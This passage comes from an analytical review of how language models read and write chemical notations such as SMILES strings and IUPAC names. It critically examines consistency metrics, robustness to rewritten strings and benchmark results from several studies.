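overall consistency = (all matches in SMILES + all matches in names) / 2N
```

N is the number of reactions, so 300 reactions give 600 comparisons for each model. False consistency is the same average, taken over only the reactions where all four answers are wrong. It measures how often a model makes the same mistake with both notations.

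Some answers would match by luck, so Yan and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance:

```
chance consistency   = Σ p(y)²
adjusted consistency = overall consistency − chance consistency
```

Here p(y) is the share of the dataset whose answer is y, and p(y)² is the probability that two independent random draws both give y. If all 300 reactions have different products, each share is 1/300 and the squares add up to 1/300, or 0.33%, so the correction matters little for reactions. An adjusted score of 1% corresponds to about eight matches in 600 comparisons.

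The models' adjusted scores ran from 0 to 1%. The reasoning models were more accurate than the others, but hardly more consistent.

### How accuracy limits agreement

Two answers can agree because both are right or because both contain the same mistake. Let a and b be the accuracies of the two sets of answers, c the share of reactions on which both are right, and w the share on which both give the same wrong product. Then:

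```
agreement = c + w
c is at most the smaller of a and b
c is at least a + b − 1
```

Suppose a model gets 10% of reactions right in one notation and 20% in the other. The share it gets right in both, c, can be at most 10%, and it reaches 10% only if the model also gets every reaction it solves in the weaker notation right in the stronger one. If successes in the two notations are independent, c is 2%.

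Identical mistakes add little to total agreement, because a prediction can be wrong in many ways. A model can put a group in the wrong place, miss a second reaction step, drop an atom or write an invalid string. If both answers are wrong on 72% of reactions and match on one in fifty of those, then w, the share of all reactions with identical wrong answers, is 1.4%, and total agreement is 3.4%.

The models in the study were probably less accurate than that. Yu and colleagues tested models on up to 500 reactions from the same dataset and found that GPT-4 predicted the right product from SMILES strings 1.6% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 3.7%. If GPT-4 did about as well in Yan and colleagues' test, its answers from SMILES and from names could match by both being correct on at most about 1.6% of reactions, however accurate it was with names. A student who knew some chemistry but rarely got a whole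 product right would also score close to zero.

LlaSMol-Mistral's consistency was no more than 1%, which is harder to explain by a lack of skill. Yu and colleagues found that it correctly predicted 63.3% of products from SMILES strings and converted 70.1% of IUPAC names into correct SMILES strings. If it used those two skills in sequence on a reaction with two named starting materials, it would reach the right product about 31% of the time (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.63). This estimate is rough, since the names in patent reactions may be harder than average. Yan and colleagues report that the model's SMILES training did not improve its accuracy with names.

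So at least one model had much of the knowledge it needed but failed to combine it. Yan and colleagues take this as a failure to grasp that the notations are equivalent, which seems fair but incomplete. SMolInstruct presents reactions in SMILES by default, so the model had little or no practice with named starting materials, and the instruction did not let it translate them first. The result is better evidence that the model learned to use its chemistry narrowly than that it lacked chemical knowledge.

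### Reading in one notation and writing in the other

In every comparison, one of the two answers is in a different notation from its question. The published accuracies count only SMILES answers to SMILES questions and name answers to name questions. A model could therefore do well on both accuracy scores and still have a consistency of zero because it can't write a name from a SMILES string.

The starting material in the borohydride example shows how demanding that can be. Its name, which opens with `5-methoxytricyclo[9.4.0.03,8]pentadeca` and ends in `hexaen-2-one`, decodes as follows:

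- "Pentadeca" means that the ring system has fifteen atoms, and "tricyclo" that it has three rings.
- The numbers 9, 4 and 0 mean that chains of nine atoms, four atoms and no atoms connect two shared atoms, which are atoms 1 and 11.
- `03,8` stands for a further direct bond, between atoms 3 and 8. In print the "3,8" is a superscript, which plain text loses.
- "Hexaen" means six double bonds, and a list of numbers in front of it gives their positions.
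- "2-one" puts the carbon–oxygen double bond on atom 2, and "5-methoxy" puts an oxygen carrying a carbon on atom 5.

The molecule contains two benzene rings, but the word "benzene" doesn't appear in its name. A reader has to work out that atoms 3 to 8 form one ring and atoms 1 and 11 to 15 form the other. Many chemists would name the compound as a derivative of dibenzosuberone, a known compound with the same ring system. Yan and colleagues argue that a model should be consistent across notations it is familiar with, but a model could have read a great many ordinary chemical names without becoming familiar with this kind. One example doesn't show how many names in the test were like this.

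To produce a name like this from the SMILES string, a model has to number fifteen ring atoms by the official rules and write the whole name without a mistake.

In Yu and colleagues' translation tests, neither GPT-4 nor Claude 3 Opus produced a single correct IUPAC name from a SMILES string. From name to SMILES, GPT-4 was right on 3.3% of molecules and Claude 3 Opus on 17.7%. If a version of GPT-4 always predicted the right product within one notation, but crossed between notations only as often as the real GPT-4 translated correctly, its consistency would be about (3.3% + 0%) / 2, or 1.7%. For Claude 3 Opus the figure would be 8.9%.

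These limits aren't strict, because writing a product differs slightly from translating a molecule and because identical wrong answers also count as matches. Still, they suggest that a GPT-4 with perfect knowledge of reactions would have scored almost as badly as the real one. If so, P(F | U) in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and the result barely changes the odds against understanding.

The same argument is weaker for the reasoning models. Yan and colleagues measured o3-mini's translation accuracy at 0.3%, but *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the model could name some molecules correctly. Newer models still make many translation errors. *ChemInsight* (2026) reports that they convert common names to IUPAC names with 44.5 to 78.8% accuracy, and to SMILES strings with 29.4 to 56.6% accuracy.

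Measured agreement also depends on how a program compares two names. Yan and colleagues count two answers as a match if they are identical, but their definition doesn't specify whether names that differ only in style count as identical. In *ChemDIRT*, Inae, Gunn and colleagues (2026) scored translations from SMILES strings to names both by structure and by exact text. One chemistry model, ChemDFM-R, named the right structure 72.2% of the time, but its name matched the reference letter for letter only 51.8% of the time. Comparing the text alone would have missed more than a quarter of its correct names.

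Yan and colleagues' four versions could partly separate these problems. A(S→S) differs from A(I→S) only in the input and from A(S→I) only in the output, so reporting the accuracy of all four would show where the failures cluster. Alternatively, the model could answer in the notation of the question, so that it never has to translate between notations, and OPSIN and RDKit could convert both answers to molecular graphs for comparison.

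### Training on both notations

The general models had probably been trained on far more names than SMILES strings, or at least on an uneven mixture. To remove that imbalance, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned three models, training them further on a specialised dataset. The models were GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019), Mistral 7B and CodeT5 (a small model for computer code). The main training set had about 76,000 reactions, each with its molecules in both notations. Each question ended with a letter, S or I, that indicated which notation to answer in, and the two letters were equally common.

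After this training, the smallest GPT-2 had a consistency of 14.7% on forward reaction prediction. Yan and colleagues stress that this is still low, but it is at least fourteen times the consistency of GPT-4o or o1-preview, which are much larger than this 124-million-parameter model. The most likely reason is that the model was trained on all four combinations of input and output.

CodeT5 did better than the other two models on reactions. Yan and colleagues think it is helped to transform one structure into another by its separate encoder, which processes the whole input before the model generates any output. Its tokeniser may also preserve more of the meaningful pieces of a string or name.

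Making GPT-2 larger, up to 1.5 billion parameters, didn't significantly improve accuracy or consistency. Training on about 964,000 reactions instead of 76,000 improved both substantially, and accuracy on SMILES questions reached 57.7%. A GPT-2 trained on the reactions from random parameters did only slightly worse than one first trained on text, so most of the skill came from the reaction data.

### Agreement on properties

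Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to predict properties. The model answers these tests with a yes, a no or a number instead of writing a molecule, so a disagreement can't come from an error in writing one.

One yes-or-no question was whether a compound stops HIV from replicating. GPT-2 gave the same answer from the SMILES string and the name for 97.3% of compounds, yet its adjusted consistency was 6.2%. Most compounds in the dataset are inactive, so two sets of random answers with the same mixture would usually agree. Chance agreement is the probability that both say yes plus the probability that both say no. With 14 active compounds among the 300, a share that fits the published scores, this gives:

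```
chance agreement = (14/300)² + (286/300)² ≈ 0.911
adjusted         = 97.3% − 91.1% = 6.2%
highest possible = 100% − 91.1% = 8.9%
```

A score of 6.2 out of a possible 8.9 is much better than it sounds. The table applies the same calculation to other results.

| Question | Model | Raw agreement | Chance | Adjusted | Highest possible | Share of the possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops HIV replicating | GPT-2 | 97.3% | 91.1% | 6.2 | 8.9 | 70% |
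| Causes a given side effect | GPT-2 | 61.3% | 55.1% | 6.2 | 44.9 | 14% |
| Enters the brain from the blood | GPT-2 | 83.6% | 56.7% | 26.9 | 43.3 | 62% |
| Toxic in clinical trials | Mistral 7B | 100% | 85.9% | 14.1 | 14.1 | 100% |

GPT-2 has the same adjusted score on the first two questions, but that score is 70% of the possible improvement over chance on one and 14% on the other. Adjusted scores from different datasets therefore can't be compared unless the maximum is reported with each score.

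Mistral's perfect agreement on toxicity isn't evidence of understanding either, because its 92.4% accuracy in both notations is exactly what a program would get by giving the more common answer for every compound. GPT-2's 95.3% on the HIV question equals the score for always answering no. Chance consistency is the same for every model on a given dataset, which suggests that Yan and colleagues calculated it from the true answers rather than each model's predictions. If so, a program that always answers no would earn the maximum adjusted score. If chance consistency were calculated from the program's own answers, it would be 100%, and the adjusted score would be zero.

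For numerical properties, Yan and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the prediction from a compound's SMILES string and the prediction from its name. For GPT-2's predictions of solubility in water, on a logarithmic scale, this difference was 4.3. The typical gap is the square root, about 2.1, which corresponds to a more than hundredfold difference in solubility for the same compound. Compared with laboratory values, the average squared error was 1.5 from SMILES strings and 3.3 from names. If the two sets of errors were unrelated and averaged zero, the average squared difference between the predictions would be the sum of those figures, 4.8. The actual difference is close to that, so the model's errors from the two notations were largely unrelated.

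This is some of the best evidence for Yan and colleagues' view, because neither the output notation nor a shortage of one kind of training text can explain it. But it comes from a small, old model that had 888 compounds to learn from, and Yan and colleagues didn't run the property tests on the large general models.

### Penalising disagreement

Yan and colleagues next tried to train the inconsistency away. For each reaction, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Let P(y) be the probability of answer y after the model reads the SMILES version, and Q(y) the probability after it reads the names. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

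```
D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )
```

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose only two products are possible, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from the SMILES strings but 0.5 and 0.5 from the names. Then D(P‖Q) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51. Because the two directions differ, Yan and colleagues used both:

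```
training loss = usual prediction loss + weight × ( D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P) )
```

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this total. There are too many possible strings to add up the divergence over all of them, so the researchers estimated it from samples of the model's own answers. They tried weights from 0.001 to 10, and a weight of 1 gave the best consistency.

The added divergence term contains no information about the right product. If a model gives the same wrong answer a probability of 0.9 in both notations, the usual loss penalises the error but the divergence term doesn't.

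Consistency rose in most of the tests, and so did the share of identical mistakes. Of the 300 test reactions, 46 went from inconsistent to consistent and 6 went the other way. Yan and colleagues classed 24 of the 46 as complicated, such as the oxidation of hydroquinone, in which the product's string differs from the starting material's in several places. For these reactions, the model often went from giving a different wrong answer in each notation to giving the same wrong answer in both. When the model had been right in one notation and made a small mistake in the other, such as writing a carbon for a nitrogen, the penalty could correct the mistake.

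Overall accuracy stayed about the same, with some exceptions. For example, Mistral's accuracy at predicting from SMILES strings whether a compound enters the brain rose from 68.3%, the score for always giving the more common answer, to 84.1%.

Yan and colleagues also tried training GPT-2 to translate between SMILES strings and names, using about 274,000 examples, before the usual training on reactions. It learned to turn names into strings with 45.3% accuracy and strings into names with 12.7%. After the reaction training, its consistency was 23.0%, up from 14.7% without the translation training, but its accuracy on reactions didn't improve. Yan and colleagues call the gain "surface-level". The gain also fits the idea that much of the inconsistency came from trouble translating between notations, because the translation training contained no reactions and still raised consistency by more than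 half.

### Whether consistency and accuracy are independent

Yan and colleagues conclude that consistency and accuracy are "orthogonal", meaning that improving one doesn't by itself improve the other. They cite the reasoning models, which were more accurate but hardly more consistent, and the divergence penalty, which made models more consistent but hardly more accurate. They also trained GPT-2 repeatedly with different random seeds and compared false consistency with accuracy across the runs. The fitted slope was −0.29 with the penalty and 0.08 without it, and the correlation was minimal in both cases.

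The word is too strong for overall consistency. If both sets of answers are 90% accurate, at least 80% of them must agree, because c can't be less than a + b − 1. At very low accuracy, agreement must also be low unless the model makes the same mistakes in both notations. The experiment with more data fits this arithmetic, since accuracy and overall consistency rose together. False consistency improved much less, so most of the new agreement came from right answers.

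The comparison across seeds avoids this link by leaving out every reaction with a right answer. Its narrower finding is that runs with slightly higher accuracy didn't repeat their mistakes across notations any more often. Runs that differ only in their random seed also tend to have similar accuracy, which makes a relationship between accuracy and repeated mistakes hard to detect.

The way Yan and colleagues measure accuracy may also explain some of the apparent independence of accuracy and consistency. Their accuracy scores leave out A(S→I) and A(I→S), the two answers that cross between notations, while every consistency comparison includes one of them. Translation practice should mainly improve those two answers, so it could raise consistency without raising measured accuracy. Similarly, a reasoning model could get much better at predicting products within each notation, but its consistency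 would stay near zero as long as it couldn't write the names.

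## Reading a structure from a rewritten SMILES string

Rewriting a SMILES string as a different SMILES string for the same molecule is a simpler test than switching between SMILES strings and IUPAC names. The notation stays the same, and if the question asks for a count, the answer is just a number.

Nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, is a convenient example. It has an aromatic ring of five carbons and one nitrogen. One of the ring carbons is attached to an amide group, in which a carbon is double-bonded to an oxygen and single-bonded to a second nitrogen.

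| Spelling | Nicotinamide |
|---|---|
| Canonical | `NC(=O)c1cccnc1` |
| Randomised | `c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O` |
| Kekulised | `NC(=O)C1=CC=CN=C1` |
| New ring number | `NC(=O)c8cccnc8` |
| Hydrogens written out | `[NH2][C](=[O])[c]1[cH][cH][cH][n][cH]1` |

### From the string to the graph

Suppose someone asks which atom is the ring nitrogen, numbering the atoms from left to right and starting at 0. A reader has to number the atoms while remembering where each branch began and which rings are still open. For the randomised string, the steps are:

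| Piece | What the reader does |
|---|---|
| `c1` | numbers this carbon 0 and opens ring 1 |
| `(` | remembers atom 0 as the start of a branch |
| `ccc` | adds carbons 1, 2 and 3, each bonded to the atom before it |
| `n` | adds nitrogen 4, bonded to atom 3 |
| `c1` | adds carbon 5, bonded to atom 4, and closes ring 1 by bonding it to atom 0 |
| `)` | goes back to atom 0 |
| `C` | adds carbon 6, bonded to atom 0 |
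| `(N)` | adds nitrogen 7 on a branch from atom 6, then goes back to atom 6 |
| `=O` | adds oxygen 8, double-bonded to atom 6 |

The ring nitrogen is atom 4 in the randomised string and atom 7 in the canonical string. Atom 7 in the randomised string is the amide nitrogen, so a model that had memorized the answer for the canonical string would pick the wrong atom.

Counting rings takes much less work. Reaching every atom in a connected molecule takes one bond fewer than there are atoms, and each matched pair of ring numbers adds one more bond. This gives:

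```
bonds = (atoms − 1) + pairs of ring numbers
rings = bonds − atoms + 1 = pairs of ring numbers
```

A reader can therefore count the rings without knowing which atoms the ring numbers join. This works for every spelling, as long as the reader ignores digits inside square brackets, which have other meanings. Even so, *Improving Chemical Understanding of LLMs via SMILES Parsing* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2025) reports that language models fail at counting rings.

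Other shortcuts depend on the spelling. Lower-case letters mark aromatic rings in a canonical string from RDKit, but a kekulised string has none, so the reader has to find rings with alternating bonds and decide whether they are aromatic. The highest ring number in a canonical string often equals the number of rings, because programs tend to number rings from 1 upwards. But a string can reuse a number after closing a ring, as in `OC(c1ccccc1)c1ccccc1`, which has two rings, both numbered 1. Using the highest number would also give a count of eight rings for the renumbered nicotinamide.

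The `@` signs can be misread in a similar way. Chemists rank an atom's neighbours by a fixed set of rules to decide which of its two mirror-image arrangements is R and which is S. In SMILES, `@` only means that, seen from the first neighbour listed, the others run anticlockwise in the order the string lists them. The same arrangement can therefore be written with `@` or `@@`, depending on that order. For example, `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` and `C[C@@H](C(=O)O)N` are both the S form of the amino acid alanine. A reader who assumes that `@` means S and `@@` means R will get the first string right and the second wrong.

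### Comparing a model's internal vectors

One way to test whether a language model recognizes two spellings as one molecule is to compare the vectors, or embeddings, that it computes for them. These are lists of numbers, and inputs that the model treats as similar tend to have vectors that lie close together. *Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations* (Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a test called AMORE, short for Augmented Molecular Retrieval.

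The original version of AMORE rewrote each SMILES string in four ways: converting it to RDKit's canonical form, writing out the hydrogens, kekulising it, or changing its ring numbers. The 2025 version adds a random atom order. The conversion to canonical form implies that not all the strings in the datasets were already in that form, so a model that has learned one dataset's conventions can encounter unfamiliar spellings in another.

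For each original string, AMORE ranks all the rewritten strings in the dataset by the distance between their vectors and the original's. The model succeeds if the closest one is the same molecule. Ganeeva and colleagues also compute the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit for near misses:

```
top-1 accuracy       = share of molecules whose own rewriting ranks first
mean reciprocal rank = average of (1 / rank of the molecule's own rewriting)
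```

If the correct rewritings of three molecules rank first, second and fourth, the top-1 accuracy is 1/3 and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

They used 3,300 molecules from ChEBI-20, a collection of molecules with written descriptions, and 918 molecules with the formula C9H12N2O. The molecules in the second set all contain the same atoms, so a model can tell them apart only by how those atoms connect.

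Ganeeva and colleagues found that the twelve models were not robust to the rewritings. The models had between 6 million and 770 million parameters, and none was a large general-purpose system. Most dated from 2022 to 2024, and nearly all were trained on SMILES strings or on a mixture of strings and text.

Ganeeva and colleagues also tested the models' output by having some of them write descriptions of molecules, a task called captioning that the team had already studied in *Chemical Language Models Have Problems with Chemistry*. The descriptions got significantly worse when the models received rewritten strings. Captions are usually scored by how many words they share with a reference description, and these scores fell in much the same way as the AMORE scores. Ganeeva and colleagues warn that a caption can score well despite a serious chemical error, since it can name the wrong kind of bond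 and still share most of its words with the reference. Rewritten strings also made some models less accurate at predicting whether a molecule blocks β-secretase, a human enzyme.

Ganeeva and Khamadeev (2025) conclude in *Chemical language models demonstrated a poor understanding of chemistry*, an article for their institute, that such models have no satisfactory understanding of the laws of chemistry. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because knowing that `c1` and `c8` can open the same ring is knowledge of SMILES, which a chemist who had never seen the notation would also lack.

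The distance between two vectors is also an indirect measure of how much of a molecule's structure a model has recovered. Several of the models learned by filling in hidden pieces of SMILES strings, which requires them to track the spelling as well as the molecule. Their vectors could contain the whole molecular graph and still lie far apart because the spellings differ. Conversely, a new ring number changes only a few characters, so two vectors could stay close even if the model recovered no structure. The drop in caption quality is stronger evidence because it shows that the spelling changed the models' output.

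Training on varied spellings may not remove the problem. According to *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026), a model trained on a new spelling of each molecule every time it appeared was only slightly more robust than one trained only on canonical strings.

### A benchmark with answers computed from the graph

*MOLECULARIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on questions that RDKit can answer exactly. The benchmark has 5,111 questions based on 849 molecules from PubChem. A counting question asks how many rings, carbons or other features a molecule has. An indexing question asks for the positions of the atoms involved, numbered as in the nicotinamide example. A generation question asks for a new molecule that meets requirements such as having exactly 13 places that can accept a hydrogen bond.

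The questions cover 30 features. Some, such as branch points and fused rings (rings that share atoms), depend only on how the atoms are connected. Others, such as the R and S labels, require chemical rules. Some prompts ask for two, three or five features at once, and an answer counts as correct only if every part is right. Each model attempted every question three times, and its accuracy is the average over those attempts.

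Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The count includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They did not test the leading closed models, and the models they did test date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what the best current systems can do.

GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, with 47.5% at high effort, 26.5% at medium effort and 15.9% at low effort. Its high-effort score fell from 55.2% on molecules in the simplest third of the complexity scale to 34.9% on the most complex. There were 1,176 questions that no model answered correctly.

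The models trained specially for chemistry did badly. The best of them, ChemDFM-R, scored 8.7%. Bartmann and colleagues compared ten of these models with the general models they were built from, and eight did worse than the originals, partly because they had become less able to follow instructions about the form of an answer. The chemistry models gave an answer of the right type, such as a whole number for a count, 18 percentage points less often than the original models.

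GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy fell from 61.5% on prompts with one question to 21.2% on prompts with five. If the five answers were independent, a model with 61.5% accuracy on each would get all five right only 8.8% of the time (0.615⁵). Because the top models all beat this kind of estimate, Bartmann and colleagues conclude that asking several questions together helps a model with each of them. The scores don't show this, because the five questions are about the same molecule, and a molecule that is easy to read makes all of them easier. A model that was always right about half the molecules and always wrong about the rest would score 50% on both single questions and sets of five, although independence would predict 3% on the sets.

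Generation questions were harder when few molecules in the benchmark's pool met the requirements, and when a prompt had three or more requirements. Bartmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can't combine what they know about separate features, but chance could also explain it. If one molecule in ten meets the requirements, a model that writes any plausible molecule will succeed about 10% of the time. It will almost never succeed if only one in 100,000 does. A chemist would probably find the rare combinations harder as well. A fair test of whether models can combine features would compare rare and common combinations that take equal skill to satisfy.

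Some failures may also come from the wording of the questions. In one prompt, the model Qwen-3 235B had to produce a molecule with exactly 31 "aromatic groups", which it interpreted as aromatic rings. Bartmann and colleagues derived the question from a real molecule in the benchmark's pool, where molecules have at most 50 atoms other than hydrogen. An atom in an aromatic ring bonds to at most three other such atoms, which allows at most 75 bonds, or 75 − 50 + 1 = 26 rings. The phrase therefore probably meant aromatic atoms, a reading that Qwen-3 considered and rejected.

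### Accuracy on rewritten strings

For each molecule, Bartmann and colleagues chose at random whether to randomise the string and whether to kekulise it. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-OSS 120B at high effort and the average accuracy of the ten best leaderboard entries.

| Spelling | Counting, GPT-OSS 120B | Counting, top ten | Indexing, GPT-OSS 120B | Indexing, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
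| Canonical | 49.5% | 33.2% | 47.2% | 30.3% |
| Randomised | 47.2% | 32.8% | 43.6% | 28.7% |
| Kekulised | 42.5% | 27.2% | 36.5% | 18.0% |
| Randomised and kekulised | 41.7% | 24.2% | 28.9% | 14.8% |

Randomising the atom order made little difference. On average, the top ten models kept 99% of their counting accuracy and 95% of their indexing accuracy. Four of the ten counted slightly better on randomised strings than on canonical ones, although Bartmann and colleagues write that performance dropped consistently for all ten under every rewriting. GPT-OSS 120B dropped 2.3 points in counting, which could be chance. On ChemIQ, an earlier benchmark, performance did drop significantly on randomised strings for several tasks.

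Kekulising the strings reduced accuracy much more. The top ten models kept 82% of their counting accuracy but only 59% of their indexing accuracy. Randomising the strings as well lowered the indexing figure to 49%. DeepSeek-R1-0528's indexing accuracy, for example, fell from 34.6% to 18.9% with kekulised strings and to 14.4% with both changes.

Part of that drop may have nothing to do with spelling, because the rows of the table seem to describe different molecules. Kekulising has no effect on a molecule without an aromatic ring, so the kekulised rows may leave such molecules out. Those rows would then contain fewer questions, which would explain their wider margins of error. Molecules with aromatic rings may also be harder to read than the average molecule. In addition, kekulised strings no longer mark which rings are aromatic, and Bartmann and colleagues acknowledge that working this out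 adds a step.

The test of ring numbers is better controlled because it compares the same questions before and after the change. Bartmann and colleagues replaced the ring numbers with random values between 1 and 100. Most of these have two digits, which SMILES writes after a percent sign, as in `%47`. The effect varied a lot between models.

| Model | Counting before | Counting after | Indexing before | Indexing after |
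|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, high effort | 43.7% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 33.6% | 33.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high effort | 36.1% | 19.5% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 25.0% | 23.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |

Qwen-3 was hardly affected, but GPT-OSS 20B lost about half its accuracy at high effort and almost none at medium effort. If the model relied on familiar ring numbers, the change should have hurt its accuracy at both levels. Long reasoning about awkward strings may have ended without a usable answer more often, but this can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

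Spelling accounts for only a minority of the errors. GPT-OSS 120B gets about half the counting questions wrong even with canonical strings, and the worst combination of spellings raises its error rate by 7.8 points.

### What went wrong in the failed answers

The models' written reasoning shows some of the shortcuts they use. In one example from Bartmann and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B, at medium effort, was given a kekulised string for a molecule with ten aromatic rings. It noted that aromatic atoms are usually in lower case, saw only capitals and answered zero, without looking for rings with alternating bonds.

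The same model had to list the R atoms in another molecule. It recalled the string for one form of alanine, inferred from it that `@` means S and `@@` means R, and applied that rule throughout. It found four of the five R atoms and missed the one written with `@`. When it had to write a molecule with four R atoms, it put `@@` on four carbons in a row, but only two of them were R.

DeepSeek-R1 failed differently when it had to find the atoms where rings meet in a large molecule. The molecule's string uses ring number 3 for three separate rings. DeepSeek-R1 correctly stated that a reused number starts a new ring, but it lost its place several times while numbering the atoms and wrote "This is too complex." It then named three atoms, only one of which was among the six correct ones. It could state the rule for reading the string but couldn't apply it reliably over such a length.

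To see how common such problems are, Bartmann and colleagues took 300 questions that no model had answered correctly and had GPT-5-mini grade the top ten models' reasoning on various skills, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (failed). They conclude that in these failed answers, the models handled basic reading and ring structure but did poorly on functional groups, properties and mirror-image forms.

This fits the two GPT-OSS models at high effort but not the other eight, according to their published grades. The worst chemical skill for those eight was following and counting connections between atoms, with an average grade of 3.0, compared with a better 2.2 for recognizing functional groups. For most of the top ten, the grades suggest reading errors more than missing chemical knowledge.

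The grades may not be fully reliable. Chemists checked only a subset, and GPT-5-mini gave the top grade for mirror-image chemistry to the answer that had treated `@@` as R.

### Counting a feature and locating it

A model can get a count right by guessing or by knowing what is typical, since most small molecules have only a few rings. A list of atom positions is much harder to guess. Bartmann and colleagues therefore paired counting questions with indexing questions about the same feature of the same molecule, leaving out hydrogens and chemical formulas, which have no positions to list.

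In the question-by-question results for the top ten models, a model passes a question if at least two of its three attempts are right.

| | Located correctly | Not located correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Counted correctly | 33% | 11% |
| Not counted correctly | 9% | 47% |

A model located a feature 75% of the time (33 out of 44) when it had counted that feature correctly, but only 16% of the time (9 out of 56) when it had counted wrongly. Bartmann and colleagues conclude that most correct counts come from reasoning about the graph.

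The test separates models that look similar on other scores. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason at length before answering, got 11.1% of counting questions right but only 1.9% of indexing questions, and ChemDFM-R got 12.9% and 2.8%. Most of their correct counts were probably guesses or based on typical values.

However, a model doesn't always need the graph to locate a feature. It can find every chlorine by looking for `Cl` and counting the atoms before it, without tracing any bonds. If a feature is absent, a model can correctly answer zero and give an empty list without locating anything. Questions about rings, branch points and other patterns of connection are a better test. GPT-OSS 120B located 44.8% of these features at high effort and counted 41.7%, so it could locate some features that it couldn't spot by their letters.

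The results on randomised strings also suggest that the top ten models have a general way of following a SMILES string that works wherever the string starts, although they often make mistakes in carrying it out. Randomising gives most atoms new positions, as it did for the nitrogens in nicotinamide, so memorised positions would be useless. A model that could only match canonical patterns should have lost most of its indexing accuracy, but the top ten kept 95% of theirs.

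This is compatible with some reliance on canonical spelling. The same models can follow bonds from atom to atom and still use lower-case letters to decide which rings are aromatic. The large losses on kekulised strings suggest that they often use the letters this way. This is a weakness, because a chemist would immediately recognize a benzene ring drawn with alternating bonds, but it is much narrower than having no grasp of molecular structure.

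Many answers could change with the spelling even if the average scores are similar, as with GPT-5-mini's results on reworded puzzles. Bartmann and colleagues could check this by asking the models every question in all four spellings, since RDKit can produce the strings and the answers automatically.

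## Separating errors of reading from errors of writing

When a model counts rings or lists atom positions, it answers only in numbers, so most mistakes come from reading the string or working from it. Reaction prediction and translation also require the model to write a molecule, so a wrong answer may come from a reading error or a writing error.

Runcie and colleagues come closest to separating errors of reading from errors of writing, in the experiments for which they designed MolJSON, the notation that lists every atom and bond. They put 78,045 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and some of those questions to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The molecules in the reading and translation questions entered PubChem between October and December 2025, after GPT-5's release, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training, although a compound can appear in other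 sources before it reaches PubChem.

| Task | The model gets | The model writes | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | a molecule in one notation | the same molecule in another | 67,806 |
| Shortest path | a molecule with two halogen atoms | the number of bonds between them | 8,757 |
| Constrained generation | a list of requirements in words | a molecule that meets them | 1,482 |

The shortest-path task removes the writing of a molecule, and constrained generation removes the reading.

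### Translation

The main translation test used 9,201 molecules with 10 to 30 non-hydrogen atoms and up to three rings. GPT-5's accuracy depended mostly on the notation it had to write.

| From | To SMILES | To IUPAC name | To MolJSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | – | 43.5% | 92.3% |
| IUPAC name | 43.7% | – | 71.0% |
| MolJSON | 48.3% | 50.3% | – |

To write the correct MolJSON, GPT-5 had to get every atom and bond right, so it must have read at least 92.3% of the SMILES strings correctly. If it reads them equally well when it has to write a name, the failures from SMILES to names divide as follows:

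```
all failures          = 100 − 43.5 = 56.5 points
reading, at most      = 100 − 92.3 =  7.7 points
writing, at least     = 56.5 − 7.7 = 48.8 points
```

At least 86% of the failures (48.8 of 56.5 points) therefore happened after GPT-5 had read the string. In the other direction, from names to SMILES, writing errors account for at least 27.3 of 56.3 points (just under half) by the same calculation.

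Reading and writing errors also tend to affect the same molecules. GPT-5 failed on 29% of the names when writing MolJSON, yet giving it MolJSON instead of names raised its accuracy at writing SMILES by only 4.6 points. Many of the molecules whose names it misread must have been ones it couldn't write in SMILES anyway.

Writing errors here include more than syntax mistakes such as a missing bracket. A model can convert SMILES to MolJSON piece by piece, from left to right, and GPT-5 probably did this, since it labelled most of the atoms `a1`, `a2`, `a3` and so on. But naming a molecule requires analysing the whole structure, and GPT-5 may have recovered every bond correctly and still failed at that analysis.

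When GPT-5 started from a name, about 22% of its atom labels were more descriptive. For example, it labeled one carbon in 1-(3-methoxypyrrolidin-2-yl)ethanone `C_acyl`, after the group the carbon belongs to. It seems to have built such molecules from the groups in the name.

In a smaller test, GPT-5-mini could hardly write SELFIES or InChI. Of 2,100 requests for a SELFIES string, it answered 13 correctly, all for molecules without branches or rings. It got none of the 2,100 InChI strings right. Only 36 of its answers were valid InChI, and 30 of those represented methane.

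### Finding the shortest path

The compound 2-bromo-8-fluoroquinoline illustrates the shortest-path task. Quinoline has two fused six-membered rings, one containing a nitrogen. One SMILES string for the compound is `Fc1cccc2ccc(Br)nc12`. The shortest route from fluorine to bromine is five bonds long and passes through two carbons, the nitrogen and another carbon. A reader finds this route only by noticing that the last ring atom, `c12`, bonds back to the first. Following the string from left to right without that bond gives a route of nine bonds.

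The name doesn't show the route either. The reader has to know how chemists number quinoline to see that positions 2 and 8 are both close to the nitrogen. In MolJSON, the reader can look up each atom's bonds in the list.

| Notation | GPT-5, all molecules | No fused rings | Fused rings | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | 92.2% | 94.8% | 89.3% | 1,854 |
| IUPAC name | 82.7% | 96.9% | 66.2% | 1,587 |
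| MolJSON | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 1,021 |

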